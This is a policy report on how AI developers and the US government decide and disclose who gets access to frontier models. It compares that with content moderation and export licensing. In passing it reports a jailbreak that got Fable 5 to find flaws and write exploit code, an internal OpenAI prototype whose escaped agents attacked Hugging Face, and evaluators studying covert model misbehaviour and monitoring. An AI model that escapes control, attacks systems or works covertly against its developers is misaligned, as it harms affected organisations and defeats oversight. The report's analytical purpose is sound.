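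OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for pilot projects at four organizations, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table uses details from that announcement, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and from two of the evaluators.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
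| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will also publish findings |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error | Sets its own priorities within agreed limits |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

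All four are examining models or the systems around them. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI also wrote that it had recently worked with METR to stress-test its monitoring and that the two had preliminarily agreed on another assessment of that monitoring. Goodfire's project looks more like technical help for OpenAI than outside review, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gave the fullest account of its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It takes no payment, though OpenAI pays for its computing. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. This rule would be useful in any review. If a reviewer of access decisions asked for the notes behind 50 refusals and received only 20, publishing those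 numbers would help readers judge how much weight to give the result.

Transluce has editorial control of its report, with two exceptions. OpenAI may ask it to remove non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second exception is large. OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research prototype. METR told the public a good deal about that model in August, but it could not have published its results under Transluce's terms.

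Transluce will also give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can hear disputes about access and redactions. The committee can then press executives about findings that the public never sees. But it is part of the organization under review, so its silence wouldn't reassure a refused applicant very much.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

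This last rule would seriously hinder a review of access decisions, because staff often know things that aren't in the files. Suppose an employee told a reviewer that managers had quietly advised against approving one-person firms. The reviewer could publish this only if OpenAI confirmed it or the decisions themselves showed the pattern. The pattern would probably be visible in a large enough set of decisions, which is another reason for a reviewer to ask for the full list before interviewing anyone.

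In these pilots, OpenAI didn't provide the employee-like access that Altman had promised. Transluce wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise described the program as much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI deserves credit for voluntarily choosing capable evaluators, but that it has not kept Altman's promise. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, though they haven't settled the details.

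Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science of losing control of AI is too young for auditing. Companies don't make standardized claims about this risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring it. An auditor's approval would rest on private judgment that nobody else could check or learn from, so she would rather see the evidence made public.

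Her objection applies less to access decisions. An auditor could check Anthropic's target times and listed credentials against the files, which are too confidential to publish. Auditing therefore suits access decisions better than the questions that embedded evaluators are now working on.

### Government testing bodies

A government body could avoid some of these problems, since it doesn't need a developer's money or goodwill to survive, but it may still need the developer's cooperation. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Semafor gave no reason from Anthropic, but reported that people in Britain feared that only Washington would get to review the most advanced models. The same day, Anthropic said it would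 give wide-ranging access to the group that had investigated OpenAI. Anthropic was therefore still accepting outside review but choosing its reviewer, which a company can do as long as testing is voluntary.

Taking part in a government review doesn't guarantee much influence over it. Adan and colleagues examined three joint testing exercises by an international network of government AI institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute, the only African member, progressed from labeling data to designing tasks, but the researchers found no record of it running a model. If several governments reviewed a developer's access decisions together, a country whose firms had trouble getting approved might likewise help write the questions without seeing the developer's files.

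The American testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. In November, an Associated Press article carried by PBS News, *AP sources* (2026), reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An informal reporting line could simply speed up communication about urgent risks. It could also let political staff influence what the center tests or concludes, and it would leave fewer records to show whether they had.

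The White House has mostly preferred that the industry police itself. An official told Curi that the companies understand what the government's voluntary framework requires and need to agree among themselves on what they want. Some officials also consider the existing evaluators too close to the companies. Semafor reported that the administration had declined to publish the framework and that organizations on the left and right had written to ask for its release. Outsiders can't check whether a company or the government has followed the framework without reading it.

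The American government has a further conflict of interest in access decisions. Anthropic works with the government to review every application for its highest cybersecurity tier, and in June officials had a say over which customers could use some new models. If a federal center that reports to the White House examined those decisions, it could be judging choices its superiors helped make.

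## Press reports and applicants' accounts of access decisions in 2026

In June 2026 the US government began to influence which customers could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The public learned of this mostly from leaked letters, unnamed officials and the companies' explanations of why customers couldn't use a new model. A few applicants have also described how Anthropic handled their requests. These accounts cover much that transparency reports leave out, but their evidence ranges in quality from copies of official letters to the word of one anonymous source.

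### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. The order gave officials 60 days to set up a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. A model above a certain threshold counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service, decides which models qualify.

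Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A participating developer can give the government a covered model up to 30 days before other outsiders get it, and can work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that get early access.

The order contains no criteria for choosing these partners and doesn't specify who decides if a developer and the government disagree. It also doesn't require anyone to give a rejected company a reason or an appeal. Like most executive orders, it includes a clause stating that it creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company left off the list couldn't sue for a breach of the order itself.

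The order told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, to make security tools easier to get for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, all of which developers tend to overlook. These tools could include covered models where appropriate. Without a public list of trusted partners, outsiders can't tell whether any rural hospital has received a covered model.

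### The directive against Anthropic

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, but only a small number of Project Glasswing partners got access to Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic.

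Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would turn off both models for every customer. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

In its first statement, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. The company understood the problem to be a jailbreak, meaning a way around a model's safeguards. Reuters then saw a copy of the letter. Its report, published by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), gave a reason that Anthropic's statement had left out. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The two accounts are compatible, because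 Lutnick could name a general danger without giving evidence for it.

Researchers at Amazon, which is Anthropic's main cloud provider and a Glasswing partner, produced the jailbreak by prompting Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested eight other models, including older and smaller ones of its own, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but according to O'Brien, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook's parent company, told reporters that he had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models didn't also pose. The government's evidence remains private, so only one side of the technical argument is public.

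A person close to Anthropic also told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. If so, officials reversed themselves within three days. Anthropic publicly claimed only that it had worked with the government for weeks to test the safeguards. The claim of approval depends on an unnamed person who probably wanted the directive to look unreasonable.

The directive was also legally unusual. One export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never before used this power, which comes from a 2018 law on emerging technologies. Others doubted that the law applied, because customers use these models remotely and the export rules don't cover remote access. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the directive as an unprecedented attempt to control the mere use of a model. Anthropic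 disagreed with the directive but obeyed it; the letter had threatened criminal and civil penalties.

*Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that more than a hundred security and technology executives asked the government to lift the ban. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, said the halt would cut short the time companies had to find flaws with Mythos before attackers had similar tools. She also warned that a ban based on nationality would split security teams that employ foreign engineers. The loss may have been smaller than some of these comments suggest, because Anthropic had said its other models, which would include the earlier Mythos Preview, were unaffected. Nobody appears to have counted how many defenders had to stop work.

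### Customers on a government list

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quoted his letter and reported that it covered more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. An annex listed the institutions. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use the model.

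In this rare case, a reporter obtained a decision figure that the developer hadn't published. Anthropic wrote only that it had restored the model for "a set of US organizations". But the figure has no denominator, because nobody outside the talks knows how many organizations Anthropic proposed, how many of them officials removed, or whether officials added any.

Four days later Anthropic was still negotiating access for other Glasswing partners, both American and foreign. Glasswing had about 200 members by then, but the government had not necessarily rejected half of them, because the annex may have included organizations outside Glasswing and most members had never had access to Mythos 5.

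The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter. Anthropic reported that the filter blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding work. It didn't say how many harmless requests were flagged, so only Anthropic could estimate how many extra refusals users received because of the settlement.

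OpenAI had its own dispute with the government in the same weeks. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported, citing one unnamed source, that two White House offices had asked the company to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of partners. The next day OpenAI released the model as a limited preview and confirmed the source's main claim, that the government had requested the limit.

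The role of officials in choosing the customers is less certain. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved around 20 companies, as did the Associated Press. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote only that the partners' participation had been "shared with the government". That could mean that officials just received a list of customers OpenAI had chosen, or that they approved each one and could have vetoed any of them. Axios also reported that OpenAI hadn't expected the government to approve each customer, which supports the second reading. OpenAI didn't name the companies, so no reporter could ask a rejected applicant what had happened.

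OpenAI wrote that government control of access shouldn't become the long-term default. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected that officials were picking winners company by company with no law or process behind them. The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on 8 July, twelve days after the preview began.

### The trusted-partner list and Gold Eagle

The June order also called for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The White House launched it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. It brought together the White House, CISA and the Treasury and Defense departments with open-source groups and infrastructure companies that officials didn't name, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The administration didn't say which agency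 would run it day to day.

Three days later, CNBC reported that Gold Eagle would also decide who could use new AI models. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the partner lists for Glasswing and for OpenAI's Daybreak would need government approval. Only one of these sources seems to have connected this to Gold Eagle.

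A White House official denied the report, saying that the administration doesn't approve releases, that any engagement with it is voluntary, and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies" (Quartz, 2026).

The order's text gives some support to the denial. It assigns software flaws to the clearinghouse and covers the choice of trusted partners in a separate section. But the Treasury, the NSA and CISA have leading roles in both, so a source could easily have confused the two, or the same officials could be doing both jobs. The June events count against the denial, because for four days Anthropic could offer Mythos 5 only to organizations in Lutnick's annex. That restriction came from export controls, though, which the government had lifted by the time of the denial.

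The official and CNBC's sources might also be describing the same arrangement from different sides. A company can be legally free to ignore a request and still believe that ignoring it would hurt the company. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues this in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks after the government forced a competitor's model offline, and the think tank thinks OpenAI must have taken note.

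The think tank also calls the directive a stark contradiction of the June order, which states that nothing in its section on AI models authorizes a mandatory license. That is too strong legally, because the clause limits how officials may read one section of the order, and Lutnick relied on a different law. But "licensing" seems a fair description of how the companies experienced the directive, since Lutnick's first letter required a license to export the models or transfer them to foreign nationals.

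Many other outlets repeated CNBC's report, which made it look better supported than it was. The coverage as a whole drew on two anonymous sources and one official denial. The Next Web's headline presented the disputed claim as fact, and in September the outlet wrote, as background to another story, that the White House had been deciding who got access. Quartz wrongly wrote in July that Fable 5 was still restricted; it had been publicly available since July 1.

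In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described trusted-partner status as one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America, though companies didn't understand the rules. As of December, no later account seems to have settled who approves the partners. The strongest evidence of a continuing government role is still Anthropic's joint review of applications for its highest cybersecurity tier.

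### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework on 1 August. Two days later, five Democratic senators sent the administration nine requests in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). They asked what the standards were for restricting a model or its customers, which officials made the decisions, and how an affected company could present evidence or appeal. They requested a public answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

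On 4 August, White House staff explained the framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The same day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three sources who said the administration wouldn't publish it. People familiar with the meeting told Semafor the same thing and added that officials were planning a public event to promote it.

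Some of the contents leaked at once. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that during the government's 30-day review, a developer would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its employees' access and log in detail who used it. Several officials, rather than a single office, would take part in the review. That could prevent one official from favoring or punishing a company, but it also makes it harder to establish who was responsible for a decision.

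The leak covered how the government examines a model but not how officials and developers choose trusted partners, which is the part that matters most to a bank or a security firm. Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry still didn't know who the partners were or which models the framework covers.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the records in August under the Freedom of Information Act. According to a declaration that Protect Democracy (2026) filed in court, the Office of the National Cyber Director replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources to search for and review the records. Protect Democracy sued that office and three other agencies on 1 September, seeking the framework, the legal authority behind it and the names of participating companies, as it announced in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret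 rules for AI model release* (2026). In a motion for an injunction, Protect Democracy (2026) also asked the court to speed up its request for records about Gold Eagle. Those records could settle whether Gold Eagle approves partners, but no ruling appears to have been reported.

*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) first reported that more than two dozen organizations wrote to the White House a week after the lawsuit to ask for the framework's release. The signatories included the conservative group Americans for Prosperity and the left-leaning Public Citizen. According to The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, the signatories argued that the government has a duty to share how it reviews powerful models, and that secrecy helps the largest developers because smaller and open-source developers have to guess what officials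 will want.

The best case for secrecy is that attackers could learn from a published framework what the government tests for and what it doesn't. The Next Web made this argument on the administration's behalf and thought that officials hadn't made it publicly themselves. But TechRadar reported that the White House had argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay private. Semafor asked for the reasons in August and got no answer.

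The argument for secrecy justifies hiding the test questions and probably the exact threshold for a covered model, but it's much weaker for the rest. An attacker gains little from knowing which office chooses trusted partners, how long the choice takes or whether a rejected company can appeal. The order classifies only the testing process, and it doesn't require officials to either publish or withhold the framework.

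### What applicants have published

Journalists covered these disputes because they involved the White House and products with millions of users. A small testing firm's rejected application rarely makes the news, so outsiders have to rely on applicants who choose to describe their experience. Only two detailed accounts seem to be public, both from applicants whom Anthropic approved for its Cyber Verification Program.

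AppSec Santa, a one-person research site about security software, published the fuller account. In spring, the site's author was studying a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that had hijacked a version of a tool made by the password manager Bitwarden. On infected computers, the worm looked for login credentials for AI coding assistants, including Anthropic's Claude Code. The author asked Claude Code to help analyze the worm, but filters blocked the request.

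The block came with a link to the verification program. The author applied at noon one day in May, citing the site's own article about the worm and articles by three security companies. Approval arrived at 3:27 p.m., within the target of two business days. When the author asked the same question, Claude Code gave a full technical explanation.

This account is quite good evidence that a legitimate request was blocked. The applicant had a clear defensive purpose, Anthropic accepted it within hours, and the only reported change between the two attempts was the approval. The wording of the request is less certain because the applicant reconstructed it from memory. The account also shows that a one-person operation could get in, at least in the program's early weeks, which counts against any claim that Anthropic admitted only large companies. One approval in three and a half hours doesn't show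 what usually happened, since the program could have answered everyone that quickly or left half its applicants waiting for a month.

Three security companies, Lyrie.ai, IRONSCALES and MIND, had announced their own approvals in May, and the author also concluded from these that a record of public security work probably helped. This is a reasonable guess, and Anthropic's later rules ask for such evidence at the higher tiers. But all four examples are approvals, so testing the idea would require finding applicants with a similar record whom Anthropic had turned down.

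Applicants who were refused have little reason to say so publicly. IRONSCALES advertised itself as the first email security vendor in the program, and MIND as the first data security company. A firm that announced a refusal would be telling its customers that Anthropic had doubts about it. The published accounts might therefore look much as they do now even if Anthropic refused most applicants.

The second account is the approval letter, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), which the recipient published on the website fintable.io in early September. The standard letter lifts the default block on dual-use work for one account.

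The letter limits the looser filters to the uses described in the application, a condition applicants could easily miss. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or revoke the looser filters if the user's activity falls outside those uses. A tester who applied to do bug bounty research and later took on an ordinary defensive project for an employer might give Anthropic grounds to act without doing anything harmful. Applicants are safest describing their work broadly, which makes applications less informative for the staff who judge them.

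The letter also directs users to a form for reporting legitimate work that the filters still block. After Anthropic removed the appeals section from its program page, approved users had a clearer way to challenge a single blocked request than rejected applicants had to challenge their rejection. The letter doesn't say why Anthropic approved the application or when the recipient applied, so the waiting time can't be worked out from it.

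The five senators wrote that a company, evidently Hugging Face, had to use a Chinese model to investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's escaped agents because American models refused too many of its requests. Their letter gives no source for this and doesn't explain whether the company had applied to a trusted-access program. If it hadn't, the case is evidence about filters rather than decisions on applicants. It still shows a weakness in vetting people only after a filter has blocked them, since a company in the middle of a break-in may be unable to wait two days, or even an afternoon, for permission to analyze the attacker's code.

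Anthropic has confirmed the general complaint without measuring it. In its June statement, it said that many users found Fable 5's safeguards too broad, and offered this as proof that the safeguards were strong. It later explained that it deliberately sets its filters to block some probably harmless requests, to be surer of catching dangerous ones, and that this safety margin was larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. That is a defensible choice for a powerful model, but readers can't judge whether the margin is the right size without knowing how many harmless requests it blocks.

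### Complaints from abroad and from smaller companies

Foreign complaints have come mainly from governments and researchers. After the June restrictions, Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026) that partner countries should help set the controls instead of having them imposed. Semafor reported that European officials were also frustrated that their access now depended on decisions in Washington.

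*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British think tank RUSI, accepts that there are good reasons to give only vetted users access to the most capable models. It objects that outsiders cannot see the criteria and that those who are refused have no recourse. It points out that the European Union also claims a right to examine AI models, but does so under a published law that sets out the regulator's powers. The commentary expects countries that feel shut out to build their own models or turn to ones that anyone can download, many of which are Chinese.

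These are policy arguments, made without an example of a foreign company that lost a contract or left a flaw unrepaired. The central complaint doesn't depend on such an example, because the directive of 12 June excluded people by nationality and the approval of 26 June admitted only American institutions. A hospital network in Lyon, for example, would have been ineligible for Mythos 5 that week even if it had met every security requirement.

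The smaller American companies that have complained are mostly AI developers, and they object to being left out of the briefings on the framework. Their complaint differs from that of small security firms that can't get access to a model, though news reports sometimes treat the two together. Without reading the framework, developers don't know how to prepare for a review, and security firms don't know how to become trusted partners. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which promotes technological innovation, told Bloomberg Government that companies would spend their time competing for officials' favor. That seems more likely if they can't find out what else would get them approved.

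### Possible wrong approvals

The press has also produced nearly all the public evidence that a developer may have given the wrong organization access. Semafor reported in June that the US government worried that Anthropic had released Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, apparently a reference to a South Korean telecommunications company.

If this is right, the government was concerned about Anthropic's choice of partners as well as its filters. In its account of 30 June, Anthropic traces the directive to the Amazon report and doesn't mention a dispute over any partner. That omission doesn't confirm or refute Semafor's report, since Anthropic may have owed the partner confidentiality. Even if the company had a link to China, whether Anthropic was wrong to approve it would depend on what the link was, what Anthropic knew about it and how the company used the model. Outsiders don't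 have this information, and without a list of Glasswing's members they can't even confirm that the company took part.

Reports in April also described unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's post of 30 June describes the safeguards on that model's successors at length but doesn't mention those reports. Unauthorized access can occur even when the right organizations were approved. An outsider can steal a member's password, or an employee of an honest member can share one, and stricter vetting of organizations would prevent few such cases. A transparency report would need to count these incidents separately from misuse by approved users, because preventing unauthorized access requires better account security, while preventing misuse by approved users requires better decisions about whom to admit.

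## Lessons from content moderation, export licensing and research oversight

Social media platforms decide which posts to remove, the US Commerce Department decides which sensitive goods a company may export, and universities decide which risky biology experiments need extra precautions. Like AI developers, they decide case by case, often on evidence that outsiders can't see. They have reported on their decisions for much longer, so auditors and researchers have had time to find flaws in the reports.

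### The audit of Meta's figures

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes quarterly figures on how it enforces its content rules. In August 2020 it promised to have an outsider check them, and it chose the accounting firm EY that November. According to Meta's *10 Years of Transparency Reporting* (2023), EY tested one quarter's figures from October 2021 to March 2022, and Meta published the result in May 2022, 21 months after its promise. Sarang wrote in *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results* that Meta gave EY the data it asked for and access to dozens of employees. EY inspected records, recalculated figures and questioned staff.

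EY's opinion appears in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022). EY agreed that Meta had suitable controls over how it prepared the figures and had calculated them fairly by its own criteria. EY gave no opinion on Meta's rules, on whether Meta had applied them correctly to any post, or on the appendix in which Meta explains its methods.

This limit affects even Meta's best figure, its estimate of how often people see content that breaks the rules. Meta has at least two reviewers label each view in a sample, with a third to settle disagreements. If those reviewers regularly failed to recognize some type of hate speech, the estimate would be too low, but EY could still truthfully say that Meta had calculated it correctly. A similar audit of an AI developer could confirm that it had refused 585 applicants without checking whether the refusals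 were justified.

The audited figures also show that, as in American health insurance, many mistakes never led to an appeal. In the last quarter of 2021, Facebook acted on 19.8 million pieces of content for child sexual exploitation. Users appealed about 800 of these decisions, but Facebook restored 180,500 pieces. For spam, users filed 21,600 appeals and Facebook restored 54.1 million pieces. A few restorations may have followed appeals from an earlier quarter, but nearly all must have happened without an appeal. An AI developer that reported only successful appeals could leave out most of the mistakes it had corrected.

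### The EU's database of moderation decisions

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives outsiders raw data on moderation decisions as well as totals. A platform that removes or restricts a post must give the user its reasons and send a version of them, without personal data, to a public database that opened in September 2023. Platforms also publish periodic reports with totals, and have had to use a standard template since the second half of 2025. The database and the reports should describe the same decisions, so researchers can compare them.

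*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) covers eight platforms and uses all 630 million entries they submitted in the second half of 2025. The table gives the number of actions each platform took on its own initiative for breaches of its terms.

| Platform | Actions in the EU database | Actions in the platform's own report |
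|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube, ads | 49.0 million | 48.3 million |
| YouTube, other content | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

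YouTube's own total for ads differs from the number in the database by less than 2%, but its total for other content is more than 170 times the database number. In some other cases, the database number was higher. For posts that outsiders had flagged as illegal, Snapchat entered 1,755,538 actions in the database and 2,961 in its report.

Trujillo and colleagues couldn't establish what caused the discrepancies. Platforms may have counted differently, interpreted the rules differently or made mistakes. X's report was much better than its database entries, so the researchers suspect that separate teams handle the two. X submitted nothing to the database on 52 of the 184 days, and its typical entry arrived a month after the decision. It labeled almost all of its roughly 218,000 entries as synthetic media and as decisions made without automation. X made most of those decisions on the day the content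 appeared, which the researchers consider implausible if only humans did the work.

A comparison like this shows outsiders which figures a platform needs to explain. Nobody could have seen the problem with YouTube's total from the report alone. But the comparison can't show which of the two figures is closer to the truth, and it would miss any decision that a platform left out of both.

Some of the problems have persisted since the database opened. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), an audit of all 353 million entries that the same number of platforms made in the first 100 days, also found the most inconsistencies at X. *Automated Transparency* (2024), which analyzed 131 million entries from November 2023, concluded that the database's structure left platforms much discretion. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) noted that Facebook and Instagram reported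 extensive fully automated moderation but had not marked any database entry as fully automated. Trujillo and colleagues found the same mismatch after the new template came in.

The law also requires large platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is, which EY had not examined at Meta. Facebook reported 100% accuracy but only 52% recall. Accuracy is the share of all content that a system judges correctly, while recall is the share of rule-breaking content that it catches. Because nearly all content is harmless, a system can miss half of the violations and still be close to 100% accurate. The same problem would arise with access decisions. If 10 out of 10,000 applicants were misusers, a developer that approved everyone would be 99.9% accurate without stopping any of them.

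The EU system is a useful example because platforms have a legal duty to report, use common categories and release data on each decision. The categories still aren't precise enough. Platforms disagree about what counts as automated, and three reported accuracy by country when the template specified language.

AI developers make far fewer access decisions than platforms make moderation decisions. The eight platforms submitted 630 million entries in six months, whereas OpenAI's latest count was 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces. If a developer published an entry for each decision, with the date, country, industry and access tier, readers could probably identify some applicants without their names. But a reviewer could read a useful share of a developer's files, which is impossible with hundreds of millions of posts. A single wrong approval for a biology model could also be disastrous,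 whereas Facebook can reverse 54 million spam decisions in a quarter and continue operating.

### How the US reports on export licenses

Export licensing is closer to reviewing requests for AI access, because officials judge a named applicant's stated purpose. A company that wants to export a dual-use item, such as a thermal camera or a chip-making machine, may need a license from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. It describes the item, who will receive it and how they will use it. The Defense, Energy and State departments can also review the application. The bureau then approves it, denies it or returns it without action.

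The Bureau of Industry and Security publishes totals for export license applications without naming the applicants. An earlier annual report already gave the numbers approved, returned and denied for fiscal year 2002. The most recent full breakdown found is in the *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*. The latest figures are in the *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*, which uses calendar years for licensing.

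| Year | Processed | Approved | Returned without action | Denied | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2002 | 10,767 | 8,735 | 1,826 | 206 | Not found |
| Fiscal 2023 | 37,943 | 32,365 | 4,998 | 580 | 38 days |
| 2024 | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | 60 days |
| 2025 | About 30,500 | Not found | Not found | Not found | 62 days |

Even the full breakdown doesn't give a clear refusal rate. In 2023 the bureau denied 2% of applications and returned another 13%. It can return an application because the item didn't need a license or because the form was incomplete, so some of these applicants were no worse off, while others went without a license they wanted. An AI developer would have similar cases, such as people who never finish the identity check or firms that ask for a high access tier and get a lower one. It could honestly report very different refusal rates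 depending on how it classified these cases.

Approval rates also depend on whether they count applications or their dollar value. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations that generally can't receive controlled American goods without a license. Between 2018 and 2023 it reviewed 3,934 applications involving Chinese organizations on the list and approved 2,641, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Releases Licensing Data, Says It Revoked 8 Huawei-Related Licenses This Year* (2024). That is about two-thirds of the applications but only 38% of their value, with $335 billion approved and $545 billion not approved. Neither percentage includes exporters who didn't apply because they expected a refusal.

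In its 2025 report, the bureau instead highlighted that it had granted only 16 new licenses for companies on the Entity List in the last nine months of 2025, compared with more than 2,100 under the Biden administration. It called this the end of "rubber-stamping". But it compared nine months with a whole presidential term, and it didn't say how many exporters had applied in either period. It may have refused many more applications, or exporters may have stopped applying.

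The bureau must report to Congress by 31 December each year under *50 U.S.C. § 4824*. The required topics, which the 2025 report goes through one by one, include processing times but not the overall split between approvals and denials, so the bureau could drop the split without breaking this law. The 2025 report came out at least two months late, since it mentions an indictment from March 2026. In a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren was still asking for the report on 2024.

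### What the average waiting time leaves out

The 62-day average covers only applications that the bureau has processed. An application that has waited two years doesn't affect the average until the bureau decides it, so a bureau that set aside its hardest cases could appear faster than it was.

*Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026) describes a July survey of companies about licensing by the US-China Business Council, a trade group that wants looser controls. Two-thirds of the companies had licenses pending for at least three months, and 31% had licenses pending for one to two years. Only 31 companies took part, fewer answered some of the questions, and those with complaints were probably the most likely to respond. The survey shows that some companies have waited far longer than the official average, but it can't show what share of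 all applications is delayed.

The bureau processed about 20% fewer applications in 2025 than in 2023, but it may also have received fewer. Warren asked it to compare the number received with the number processed. The bureau has handled more applications faster in the past, processing 41,446 in one earlier year in an average of 26 days, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Enforcement Measures See Big Jump*. It partly blames the 43-day government shutdown in late 2025 for the delays.

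A bill introduced in April, the *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026*, would make the bureau's figures harder to misread. According to a summary by Congress Docket, the bureau would have to report how many applications it had received, approved, denied and returned; the median processing time as well as the average; and how many applications had been pending for 90 days or more, and why. Anthropic has promised applicants target times, so if it published the same figures for its own applications, readers could see how often it meets them.

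The *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025) provides one model for sharing sensitive details without publishing them. It covers applications to export to listed organizations in certain countries, including China. The law requires an annual report to two congressional committees that gives the names of the exporter and the recipient, a description of the item, its estimated value and the decision. It exempts those details, but not the totals, from public disclosure. The first report was due in August 2026. A lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Exporters Should Weigh Impact of New BIS Licensing Transparency Law* (2025) warned that a leak could damage a company's reputation before it had time to sue. Applicants to an AI program could reasonably have the same worry.

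### Two audits of licensing decisions

The Commerce Department's inspector general has checked individual decisions, which EY did not do at Meta. *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (Scott, 2024) describes an audit of exports to China. The auditors randomly sampled 76 of the 17,801 applications that the Bureau of Industry and Security approved between October 2017 and September 2022. They read each file, checked the recipient against government lists, and interviewed the officer responsible. They found no approvals that had broken the rules.

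Finding no errors in the 76 sampled cases is good evidence that officers usually followed the rules, but the auditors overstated its precision by giving a margin of error of zero. If this had been a simple random sample, they could have been 95% confident only that the true error rate was below about 4%, which would still allow for almost 700 improper licenses. The 4% figure is rough because the actual sample included extra cases from some groups.

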